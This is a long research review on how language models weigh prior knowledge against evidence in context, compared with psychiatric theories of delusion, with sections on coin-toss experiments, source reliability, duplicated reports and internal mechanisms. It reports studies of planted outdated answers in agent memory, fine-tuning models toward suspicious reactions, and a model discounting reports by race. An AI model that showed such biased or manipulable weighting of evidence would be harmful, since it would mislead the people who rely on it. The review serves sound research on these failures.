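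A single weight in the table may combine two kinds of behaviour. When the question was about the next hundred tosses, Qwen3-235B gave the summary the weight of 100 observations. But in 74% of its answers after the new tosses, the model repeated the summary's proportion unchanged, while the rest included answers that took the new tosses into account. The figure of 100 is an average over both kinds of answer, so it may not measure how firmly the model held a belief.

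Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions before running the models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. Their predictions that the weight would change with the question and the form of the evidence held in five of six cases. Their more detailed predictions about how the weight would change held in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate. We can therefore be fairly confident that the weight is unstable, but much less confident about how it will vary in an untested model.

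### Beliefs with no text behind them

Li and colleagues suggest that these models store no count of the evidence and instead make a new estimate from the text in their context each time they answer. The weight then depends on what the model recovers from that text. This would explain why layout and wording matter so much, since they affect what the model recovers.

They tested this by steering a model into a belief that the text did not support. They altered Llama-3.1-8B's activations once, at the end of a record of sixteen coin tosses, and the model then predicted as if the record had contained more or fewer heads. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of this shift remained, whereas 42% of the difference between real records remained. A passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the shift, so the new evidence removed it, not just the extra text. Qwen3-8B showed a similar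 pattern.

Qwen3.8-27B, however, kept at least as much of the artificial shift as of a real record's effect. This may be because most of its layers carry forward a running state instead of looking back at earlier text. But it is also a newer model, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

These results limit how far steering can be treated as a change in the prior. Bigelow and colleagues steered the model at every step as it read, which produces a constant shift in the log-odds that evidence can outweigh but never remove. In the two smaller models, a single alteration lasted only until relevant evidence arrived. A real prior should gradually lose influence as evidence accumulates, and neither form of steering behaved quite like that in these models.

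The researchers also tried to transfer weight directly. They took the difference in activations between records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to a short record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record was still worth only 3 to 5 observations, compared with 17 for the long one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 2 to 3 and 21. Copying the activations at the end of a long record into a short one didn't work either. These results are evidence against a simple internal setting that a researcher could turn up or down, though a stored weight could still exist in a form that neither method captures.

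### What changes when a model writes the numbers down

Three of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, came close to the right weights when they reasoned in writing before answering. They weighted 64 tosses as 58 to 67 observations, whether the evidence was a record or a summary. Without the reasoning, they weighted a record as 17 to 30 observations and a summary as 16 to 107.

The written reasoning shows that the models counted the old heads and tails, added the new ones, and calculated a proportion from the total. If a model miscounted, its answer reflected the mistake. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. When the written and true counts led to different answers, Qwen3.8-27B gave the one based on the written count in 179 of 183 cases. The old evidence had the right weight because the number of old tosses, 64,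 was now in the text. The improvement required long reasoning, typically 1,900 to 11,100 tokens for a record of 64 tosses and the new ones, depending on the model.

Writing out an answer helped less when the prompt gave only a source's estimate of the coin's bias, with nothing to count. The models then had to choose how much weight to give the estimate. About half of Qwen3.8-27B's written answers ignored the source after the new tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right.

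The strongest commercial models did much better than the open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses a weight of 66 whether it read them as a record or a summary, and Gemini 4 Argon gave them 58 to 64. GPT-6 Sol weighed a record almost correctly, at 67 to 72, but gave a summary only 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned briefly before nearly every answer, because users can't switch its reasoning off, while the other two had reasoning switched off. So the instability in the open models isn't a fixed limit of language models. We can't tell from the replies whether the commercial models store a weight or calculate it each time.

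These results matter for programs that shorten a long conversation by replacing it with a summary. The summary may preserve the model's current answer but make that answer much easier or harder to change later. Since the error can go either way, no single correction would fix it.

### How reliable is the reporter?

The evidence so far has mostly been direct. In a knowledge conflict, the evidence comes from a source that may be wrong, so the model also has to estimate the source's reliability, which is r in the log-odds sum. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models to state r.

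In their game, one of two urns contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip and has to judge which urn it came from. Another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The reports are true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this. If the share of red chips in the red urn is p, and the share of blue chips in the blue urn is also p, then a report of red from someone who tells the truth with probability q should add

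log { [(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] / [p − q(2p − 1)] }

to the log-odds of the red urn. With p at 0.8, a chip that the model sees for itself adds 1.39. A report that is right 80% of the time adds 0.75.

The researchers tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in ten configurations, varying the model and how much it reasoned. They told each model to use Bayes' rule and to state the reporter's reliability before combining the evidence. In nine configurations, the arithmetic was almost exact. The models differed mainly in the reliability they chose. Claude Opus 5 never chose 0.5, which makes a report worthless, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it in 73% of sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra nearly always chose either 0.5 or 1, so it treated a stranger's report as either worthless or certainly true.

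The models had no information about how honest the reporter was, so a first guess of 0.5 or 0.9 isn't a mistake, but it is harder to defend a guess that depends on a description unrelated to honesty. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna chose 0.5 for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it chose another value, it trusted Black reporters slightly more than white reporters (0.85 against 0.81). Arnold and colleagues think the model was trying to avoid using race and ignored the report along with the description.

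With less reasoning, Luna treated many more reports as worthless after a sentence warning that reports were not always accurate. The share rose from 34% to 72% for Black reporters and from 13% to 37% for white ones, while Luna's average trust in the reports it used fell only from 0.83 to 0.77.

Information about the reporter's record worked much better. In a longer version, the models estimated the reporter's reliability in each of twelve rounds, received a score for the estimate's accuracy, and then saw whether the report had been true. Luna's estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, about what an ideal observer who started with no idea of the reporter's honesty would reach in so few rounds. Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 also began by dismissing most reports and ended close to the reporter's true reliability of 80%, while Opus started too trusting and lowered its estimate.

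When Luna received scores but never learned which reports were true, it stayed at 0.5 in nearly every session. The scoring rule may explain this. The score was one minus the squared error, so an answer of 0.5 earned 0.75 whether or not the report was true. Answering 0.5 can therefore be a way to avoid a bad score rather than an estimate that the reporter is right only half the time.

This study comes closest to showing the error that the psychiatric theory describes. Like the driver who reasoned well from a false belief about the reliability of the oversensitive warning light, most of these models combined the evidence correctly after choosing a questionable reliability. But the instructions made them write the reliability down first, and Li and colleagues found that writing numbers down changes how models use evidence. We don't know whether a model forms a similar estimate when it reads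 an ordinary web page and nobody asks for one. The models' explanations don't settle this, because similar explanations came with reliability values anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

### A precision that changes with the question

When they answered directly, most of the open models gave the same 64 tosses different weights depending on whether the tosses appeared as a list or a count and on which of two equivalent questions followed. Suppose, similarly, that someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees, and one thermometer reading barely changes the estimate they say aloud but greatly changes the one they write down. We could calculate a precision for each case, but it would be odd to call either one the precision of their belief.

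A model can give the same answer as Bayes' rule and still lack a stable precision. If a model keeps saying "Argentina" after reading the match report, "the prior was too precise" may accurately describe that answer, in the sense that the report moved the model less than it should have. But it doesn't follow that the model stores a setting whose value is too high, or that the same setting would make it underweight evidence on other questions. The phrase explains more if the weight stays the same across wordings and formats, because it then predicts answers that nobody has measured yet.

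The same doubt applies to patients, because researchers also infer their weights from behaviour and the results change from task to task. However, the tasks in the psychosis studies differed in much more than the wording of a question, and usually involved different people. Showing the same patients the same evidence as both a list and a count would be a closer comparison.

Even the content of a belief can depend on how the experimenter measures it. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next coin toss, its predictions followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74. When it estimated the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, the slope was 0.02, so the record hardly affected its answer. The pattern was almost exactly reversed for a statement of the coin's bias, which affected the estimate much more than the prediction. Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap in a task about film ratings,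 where larger models were better at inferring the type of viewer from the ratings but did not reliably use this to predict the viewer's next rating.

### From coins to capitals

The coin experiments are most relevant to evidence in the prompt. Their results suggest that twenty customer reviews could affect a model's later answers quite differently from a summary of those reviews. They also show that agreement with Bayes' rule on one question doesn't establish how a model will respond to new evidence.

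They are less informative about a fact such as the capital of Poland. The model learned that fact in training and can't reread the text it learned from. The fact also has no obvious count of observations behind it. Counting the documents that mention Warsaw wouldn't provide one, because many of them copy one another and nobody knows how many should count as much as a single web page the model reads. A stored fact could therefore be much firmer than a belief that a researcher creates by steering. Models follow false documents less often when they were more confident beforehand or when the subject is famous, which suggests that they hold some facts more firmly than others. It doesn't show that this firmness is a single quantity that stays the same across questions.

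*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on school science and general knowledge. In some of the results, the models seem to weigh evidence sensibly. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 85% to 94% after it read correct supporting text, and both models were more confident when the text came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post. But irrelevant text, which should have made no difference, lowered GPT-3.5's confidence to 71%. On mathematics problems, misleading text raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

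These figures can't be converted into weights like those for the coins. The confidence applies to whichever answer the model gives, so a model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one may be as confident as before, even though its belief in the right answer has dropped sharply. To measure the weight of a fact, a researcher would have to track the model's confidence in the same two answers as contrary documents accumulate, and repeat the test with different wordings.

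Li and colleagues did not test retrieved documents or beliefs acquired in training, but they suggest an experiment that would test such trained beliefs. Researchers could train two copies of a model to make the same prediction about a coin, one by showing it many tosses and the other by teaching it the probability directly, and then give both the same contrary evidence. If the copy trained on tosses changed its prediction more slowly the more tosses it had seen, training would have stored something like the weight of the evidence along with the answer.

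## Which patterns of delusional reasoning appear in language models?

Even without a stable precision, a language model could make the same kinds of mistake as a person with delusions. To check, we have to match each failure to the right part of the psychiatric theory, and it is easy to get the match backwards. The canonical account mainly explains how delusions begin, rather than why they persist, which seems the closer parallel to a model that keeps giving an outdated answer.

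| Stage of the delusion | Fault, according to the theory | Similar failure in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Forming | Priors too weak, or incoming signals too strong | Answers "London" after one false sentence |
| Established | High-level belief too strong | Answers "Argentina" despite the match report |

In a patient, both faults affect the same belief, which forms on slight evidence and then survives much better evidence against it. The model that answers "Argentina" is still giving an answer that used to be true and that it learned from a great deal of text. A closer parallel would be a model that answers "London" because of one sentence and keeps giving that answer after it is shown an atlas.

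### Holding on to an answer, or dropping it

Jeripity Venkata found that models followed a false sentence less often after giving their own answer, but the next message also warned them of a disagreement, which may have contributed to the drop. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* by changing little except whether the model could see its earlier answer.

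Models first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the researchers recorded the probability of each choice. The next message described a second language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They left the model's first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the others. Researchers could not hide a first answer from human participants in this way, because they would remember it.

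When the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, switched answers 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. The table shows how far its final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

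Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident, even without any advice. The answer wasn't new evidence, because it came from knowledge the model still had. In the terms of the Fisher task, Gemma counted its prior twice. Patients and controls over-counted the prior about equally, so this doesn't make Gemma more like the patients than like the controls.

In another test, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and presented a wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed about 75% of these planted answers and kept the rest. It changed 9% of its real answers, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

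When its answer was hidden, Gemma made the opposite mistake: contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. For agreeing advice, the figure was only 1.1. Overestimating the adviser's reliability would not by itself explain this difference, because it should have given both kinds of advice too much effect.

The point at which Gemma switched is even harder to explain by precision. With two possible answers, an ideal reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below 77% for an adviser that was right 50% of the time, below 92% for one that was right 60% of the time, and below 96% for one that was right 70% of the time. The prompt stated that 50% was chance level, so the first adviser's answer should have added zero to the log-odds, however heavily Gemma weighted it. Giving the prior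 too little weight wouldn't explain the switch either, because this moves the log-odds closer to zero without changing which answer is more likely. Gemma seems to have treated disagreement itself as a reason to change its answer.

Several of the accounts Lincoln and colleagues reviewed propose that patients do the reverse and discard evidence against a delusion. Gemma looked more like these patients when it could see its own answer. Even then, it gave contrary advice about twice as much weight as it should have, after allowing for the boost from seeing the answer, so the two errors partly cancelled out. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more to answers they could see. All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

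### Strong evidence first, or last

Ashinoff and colleagues proposed that a bias towards early evidence keeps delusions fixed. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how the order of evidence affects language models in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They turned criminal trials at London's Old Bailey into a game in which a language model acts as the court. In one case, George Gowens is accused of taking a banknote from Ann Griffiths, and the evidence includes her claims that he tore it from her hand and that she was not drunk. The models received each trial's evidence in three instalments, with either the most or the least incriminating items first, and decided after each instalment whether to convict.

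All six models convicted more often when the incriminating evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the conviction rate fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues call this a primacy bias, but such a bias should have kept the conviction rate high after a strong opening. The fall could be correct if the later items pointed to innocence. The models may also have averaged the evidence instead of adding it. For example, if a strong item is worth +3 in log-odds and a weak one +1, adding them gives 4, but averaging them gives 2, which is lower than the strong item alone. A model that averages would therefore lower its estimate of guilt after receiving more evidence of guilt.

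The results of Kawada and Kellis suggest a bias towards late evidence instead. In nine models doing arithmetic, the log-odds of the earlier belief kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of their proper value when a new answer was proposed. At a weight of 0.4, a model that was 95% sure would respond as if it had been only 76% sure. If a model applies such a discount each time evidence arrives, older evidence counts for less and less. With a weight of 0.5, evidence worth +1 in log-odds followed by evidence worth −1 leaves −0.5, while the reverse order leaves +0.5. Two pieces worth +1 each would add up to only 1.5. Kawada and Kellis report that order matters and that repeated evidence adds less than its full value.

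When given competing passages, PaLM 2 favoured the later one and ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one. Passage order affects models, but they don't consistently show the primacy bias that the clinical proposal depends on.

### The same evidence counted again

Patients in the Fisher task over-counted the evidence, which was their clearest difference from controls. A language model could make a similar mistake when several documents repeat a single source.

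But some double counting is unavoidable. Suppose A and B are the only options, and a reader who thinks they are equally likely sees two reports that favor B, each right 80% of the time. B is then 94% likely if the reports are independent, but only 80% likely if one copied the other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports can give the right probability in both cases. To test a model fairly, researchers therefore have to tell it which reports are copies.

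In one condition of *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), models read false claims about invented people, so stored knowledge could not help them. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6% of the claims when each appeared in one news report and 71% when each appeared in three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, the figures were 21% and 90%. A note explaining that all three reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model.

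Ten copies persuaded these models less than three did, so they were not simply counting reports. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so it seems to have responded to the number of outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note about reprints, but too strongly. It accepted 64% of the claims after a single report but none after three copies with the note, although three copies of a report provide the same evidence as one.

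In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources about a hidden yes-or-no fact, with everything needed to calculate the exact answer. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt said how closely the errors within a source were linked. When they were fully linked, three reports from one source should have counted as one. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9, Qwen2.5-32B as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. Starting from even odds, one such source should leave a reader 65% confident, but counting it as 5.5 reports raises that to 97%.

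Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. Both reasoned before answering, while the other models had reasoning switched off, which may explain much of the difference. GPT-6 Luna erred in the other direction, and its most common answer was the starting probability given in the prompt. Haiku also counted three *independent* reports as 3.9, so part of its error was a general overreaction to agreement. Telling Haiku to use only one report from each source nearly eliminated its error for fully linked reports but tripled its error for independent ones.

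A model may also reread its own output. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated answer in the memory of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. The agents retrieved this answer six times before the researchers added a verified correction. Agents that had only read the outdated answer never gave it after the correction. Those that had saved a new record after each retrieval gave it in 20% to 23% of cases, although the six new records contained no new evidence.

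This resembles Corlett and colleagues' proposal that a delusion grows stronger each time the brain recalls it and stores it again. But the old records sometimes pushed the correction out of the search results. In those cases the correction never reached the model, so the model could not have given it too little weight.

Jardri and colleagues suggest that inhibition in the brain normally prevents the same evidence from being counted repeatedly. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) applies the same idea to groups of models that exchange messages. In its example, every model reads a patient's chart that suggests a heart attack, and three of them each hold one test result. The results together point to a torn aorta, but the models keep repeating the chart to one another. A filter that sent each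 model only the evidence it lacked, and sent it only once, raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points across three sets of problems.

The filter also withheld the other models' reasoning and answers, which accounted for a large part of the gain. But repetition alone also reduced accuracy, even for a single model, when the researchers repeated each shared sentence eight times. Siboni and colleagues claim that the filter and the brain share a principle, but they don't claim that the two share a mechanism.

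### Deciding too soon

In the beads task, people with delusions tend to ask for fewer beads before they decide. A comparable test for a language model would let it request documents one at a time and count how many it read before answering. The news experiment is only partly comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report but could not ask for a second one.

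Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent haste came from having to answer true or false. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", its acceptance rate after one report fell from 64% to 11%. Believing one report may also be sensible, like stopping after two beads in the beads task. The models knew nothing else about the people in the reports, and they accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rate.

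### Training a model to be suspicious

In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) tried to produce disorder-like patterns in two open models. They trained the models on 1,000 everyday situations, each with four possible reactions. One version of each model learned to choose suspicious reactions, another depressed and withdrawn ones, and a third healthy ones. For example, if a neighbour looks at your house, the suspicious reaction is to conclude that they are monitoring you and close the blinds. During training, the models produced only the number of the chosen reaction.

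The suspicious and depressed versions then used more negative or threatening words to complete open-ended sentences such as "People are ...". They also favoured the more disturbed answers on questionnaires designed for patients, and the two versions differed from each other. So training on a narrow set of choices can change how a model interprets unrelated situations.

Milano and Marocco describe the result as consistent with altered priors. However, the suspicious options often stated a suspicious interpretation as well as an action, so the models may have learned the interpretation directly. Sentence completions and questionnaires can't show whether a suspicious model resists evidence. Researchers would have to tell the model that the neighbour was looking for a lost cat and see whether its interpretation changed.

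### How close are the matches?

| Pattern | Finding in people | Finding in models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much weight on new signals | Patients over-counted evidence in the Fisher task, but some other tasks found the reverse | Prior discounted to 0.20–0.65; contrary advice counted 2.6 times | Similar, but one wrong weight can't explain it |
| Resistance to correction | Part of the definition of a delusion | Gemma switched less often when it could see its answer (39% against 85%) | Partial match; healthy people also favour their own choices |
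| Order effects | Proposed bias towards early evidence | Order matters, but in no consistent direction | Weak match |
| Double counting | More over-counting of evidence in patients | Three linked reports counted as 2.9 to 5.5 in some models, and as one in the strongest | Closest match, but healthy people do it too |
| Jumping to conclusions | Fewer beads before deciding | One report persuaded Gemini 2.5 Flash of 93% of false claims | No verdict, because the models could not ask for more |
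| Suspicion | Paranoid delusions are the most common kind | Training on suspicious choices spreads to other text | Similar content; resistance to evidence untested |

### What keeps a delusion going

Delusions can last for years, but a model that accepts "London" in one conversation will normally answer "Warsaw" in the next, because reading a false sentence doesn't change its weights. An agent's memory can carry an error between sessions, but deleting the stored records removes it.

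Delusions also tend to concern things that matter deeply to the person. Lincoln and colleagues mention trust, self-worth, love, guilt and death among the usual themes. A patient who is wrong about a neighbour may lose a friend, but a model has no comparable stake in getting the capital of Poland right.

A model cannot avoid a document that is already in its prompt the way a frightened patient can avoid the neighbours. An agent that chooses its own searches could miss contrary evidence, but there is no reason to assume it would do so out of fear. According to one account in the review, ordinary anxiety about changing one's view of the world could preserve a delusion even after the original fault in the brain has gone. Nothing in a conversation reinforces a model's beliefs the way relief reinforces a patient's, because the model's weights do not change during the conversation.

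If avoidance and relief keep delusions fixed, a system that shared only the patients' faulty weighting should pick up false beliefs easily and lose them just as easily. When its first answer is hidden, Gemma behaves more like such a system than like a person with an established delusion.

### The missing experiment

The Fisher task would be easy to give to a language model. Numbers in the prompt could replace the baskets and the fish, and the researcher could read the probability of each answer directly. After several hundred combinations, the researcher would fit simple Bayes, weighted Bayes and circular inference to the answers and compare their scores, as Jardri and colleagues did. Nobody seems to have fitted the circular inference model to a language model's answers in this way.

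Parts of the experiment exist. *CogBench* (2024) used a wheel of fortune and two urns to estimate how much weight language models give to priors and to evidence. Kawada and Kellis measured the weight of the prior, and Shao and colleagues the weight of repeated reports. Cheng and colleagues used a standard formula from economics, which in log-odds is

log-odds after = α × (log-odds of the prior) + β × (log-odds of the evidence)

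They mostly used it to make models imitate biased people, instead of estimating α and β for the models' own behaviour.

Estimating α and β would not be enough to detect circular inference, because a β of 3 could mean that the model counted the evidence three times or that it overreacted to evidence it counted once. In the formula above, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prior, but in the circular model it adds less when the prior is already strong, provided trust in the sources is less than complete. To distinguish the two, the experiment needs many combinations of weak and strong priors with weak and strong evidence. As with the human version, the researcher should also vary the order and check the fitting procedure.

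Even then, a direct copy of the task would not address the main question about knowledge conflict, because the baskets and the fish would both be in the context. A second version should measure the model's confidence in facts it learned in training, use those facts as the prior, and present documents of stated reliability as the evidence.

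## What inside the network sets the balance between memory and context?

Experiments on a model's answers can show how much weight the model gave a document, but not how it arrived at that weight. If precision weighting is the mechanism, some part of the network should hold an estimate of the document's reliability. Researchers can look for that part directly in an open model, because they can read and alter every number it computes, whereas they have no comparable access to a patient's brain.

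### How the network builds an answer

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer adds its output to the stream.

Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads as routers that carry information from one token's stream to another's. Feed-forward layers process what is already in a single stream. For example, once a head has brought "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", a feed-forward layer can combine the two into the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge.

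After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. It follows that

log-odds of London over Warsaw = score of London − score of Warsaw

Every head and feed-forward layer adds to the stream, so each one raises or lowers this difference, apart from a rescaling step at the end. If copying from the document contributes +3 and stored knowledge contributes −2, the total is +1, and "London" gets about 73% of the probability that the two answers share. This sum resembles an ideal reader's log-odds only in that both add up contributions. The ideal reader sets the document's contribution according to how reliable the document is, but we have to find out what sets it in the network.

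### Following one conflict

Take the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The network can get "Warsaw" only from its weights and "London" only from the text.

When a model completes "The capital of Poland is", earlier layers add what it has learned about the country at the token "Poland", and later attention heads carry the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) distinguishes mover heads, which attend to the subject ("Poland"), relation heads, which attend to the relation ("capital of"), and mixture heads, which attend to both. Remembering a fact therefore depends on attention too, so attention isn't limited to carrying information from the document, nor feed-forward layers to supplying memory.

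Copying works in a similar way, except that the heads attend to "London". In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin and colleagues blocked these routes in GPT-2 XL, an old model with 48 layers, by stopping the last token from attending to chosen words in nine consecutive layers at a time. They found that the last token takes the document's answer from the false city and the stored answer mainly from the country's name in the same sentence, so the false sentence also helps the model recall Warsaw. The two answers conflict in the later layers, where the heads' outputs merge.

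Fouilhé and colleagues tracked this competition with the logit lens, a method that applies the final scoring step to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. In every model family they tested, one answer scored clearly higher than the other only in the second half of the network.

Signs of the conflict appear earlier. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers) to tell whether a passage agreed with Llama 3 8B's stored answer or contradicted it. The probe did no better than chance in the early layers, but its accuracy began rising around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layer 14. A second probe predicted which of the two answers the model would give, and its accuracy kept improving until layer 16.

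The first probe's signal resembles a prediction error, but it doesn't show how much weight the error deserves. A probe shows only that information is present, not that later layers use it. The main test used passages with swapped names, which often contradict themselves, so the probe may have detected those contradictions as well as conflicts with memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that probes trained on conflicts can fail to separate the source of an answer from how the model settled the conflict.

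*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* describes a probe that researchers can apply to any name, and reports that traces of conflicting knowledge remained across the layers. A model that answers "London" from the text may therefore still carry "Warsaw" from memory. This fits the idea that the model sometimes reports the text without changing its estimate of the truth.

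When several sources agreed, their contributions gradually added up, and the total determined their influence on the answer. Independent evidence should add up this way, but three copies of one report would too, unless another part of the network detected that they were copies. This could be why some models count linked reports several times, although nobody seems to have traced that error through a network.

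### Heads that change sides

The idea that particular heads favour either memory or context goes back to Yu and colleagues (2023) and Ortu and colleagues (2024), who calculated how much each head adds to the score of each answer. Jin and colleagues named the two groups memory heads and context heads, and steered models by switching off one group. If these roles were fixed, the strength of the context heads would be a natural candidate for the document's precision.

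Li, Chen and Tong (2025) report in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the roles of attention heads are not fixed. They gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, either one false sentence or a fluent false passage, then asked it about capital cities. They repeated this with individual heads switched off, one at a time. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer in the one-sentence case, with changes in percentage points.

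| Head removed | After one false sentence | After a fluent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

Two of the four effects reversed, although both kinds of document supported a false capital. An attention head's effect apparently depends on what earlier layers have put into the residual stream.

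The effects of removing heads also weren't additive. After a fluent false passage, Gemma gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%. Removing the top ten raised it only to 14%, even though removing any one of the ten alone had raised it.

Six of the 26 attention blocks did behave consistently. Removing any one of them raised the probability of the true answer whether the prompt contained no conflict, one false sentence or a whole false passage. Li, Chen and Tong built a method on this kind of consistency. It uses four examples to select attention heads that help in every condition, saves their outputs on a first run, and adds scaled copies on a second. This almost completely reversed the models' preference for false passages. But a person has to decide in advance which source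 the model should follow, and the method doesn't check whether a passage is true.

Models can also ignore a document for more than one reason. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2025 study that used interventions to confirm two faults. Attention heads can fail to retain information from the document, and feed-forward layers can add too much stored knowledge and overwrite it. Jeripity Venkata offers these as reasons why documents suppress stored knowledge, but both should instead favour a stored answer such as "Argentina".

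In precision terms, the first fault gives the evidence too little weight and the second gives the prior too much. The coin experiments could not tell the two apart, but looking inside the network can. The two faults would need different repairs.

Another possibility is that the network contains a component dedicated to resolving conflicts. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for one in a related case, where a model has learned two contradictory facts in training. They further trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two conflicting universities or employers. In GPT-2 XL, confidence rose from layer to layer as usual until layer 40, then fell as the second answer emerged.

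Pham and colleagues found no heads that generally resolved conflicts between stored facts. Replacing one layer's attention output with the output from a case without a conflict changed GPT-2 XL's answer for fewer than a quarter of the invented people, and this worked less well for real facts. Separate groups of components may store the competing facts. These results leave open whether any component resolves conflicts with a document, because the model then has a text to compare with its memory.

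### One direction that works as a switch

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the mechanism that chooses between memory and context, rather than the attention heads that carry the answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of prompts. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use nothing else. The prompts in each pair differed only in this instruction.

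The researchers first trained the model to follow such instructions. They then ran it on one prompt, replacing its attention outputs at the last token with those from the other prompt. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. "London" did not become likely until after layer 24, so the middle layers seem to determine which source to use, and later layers retrieve the answer. This timing roughly matches the probe results from a closely related model, where probes detected the conflict by layer 14 and the coming answer by layer 16.

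Minder and colleagues then searched layer 16 for a single direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the numbers in the stream. If h is the stream and u is a direction of length one, they replaced h with

new h = h − (u·h)u + c·u

The subtraction removes the stream's existing component along this direction, and the last term adds a chosen amount, c. Setting c to 6 pushes the model toward using the context, and setting it to −6 pushes it toward using its memory. Ordinary activation steering adds a constant to the existing value and so acts like a shift in the prior, whereas this operation replaces that value.

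They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered "London" with one setting and "Paris" with the other. The specially trained model got 95% of pairs right with written instructions, and 83% when the direction was set by hand instead. The standard chat version got 73% with the same direction set by hand, though it had received none of the special training and did much worse with written instructions. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The two instructions lay further apart along this direction in versions of Llama that were better at the task (correlation 0.908).

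This is the clearest causal evidence that a simple internal control can determine whether a model relies on memory or context. But the direction was trained to represent an instruction, so it may explain why telling models to use their own knowledge changes their answers so much without explaining what sets the balance when the prompt doesn't specify a source. The experiments did not test whether the value changes when a document comes from a better source. Minder and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether a model could learn to set the control by itself.

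The direction worked best when the answer appeared word for word in the context. It worked less well when the context changed one step of a sum and the model had to calculate the rest, so part of what the direction controls is copying.

A single direction also puts memory and context at opposite ends of one scale, so more of one means less of the other. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) uses two directions instead, which can also describe a model that draws on both sources or on neither. In this analysis, step-by-step reasoning lay close to the context direction. That would make sense if a model processes its own earlier reasoning much like any other text in its context.

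### The pull of common answers

A model's prior can also be a preference for common strings of words. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied this kind of prior in Llama 3 8B. In one task, the model had to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. It wrote out the correct letters, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then answered "infield".

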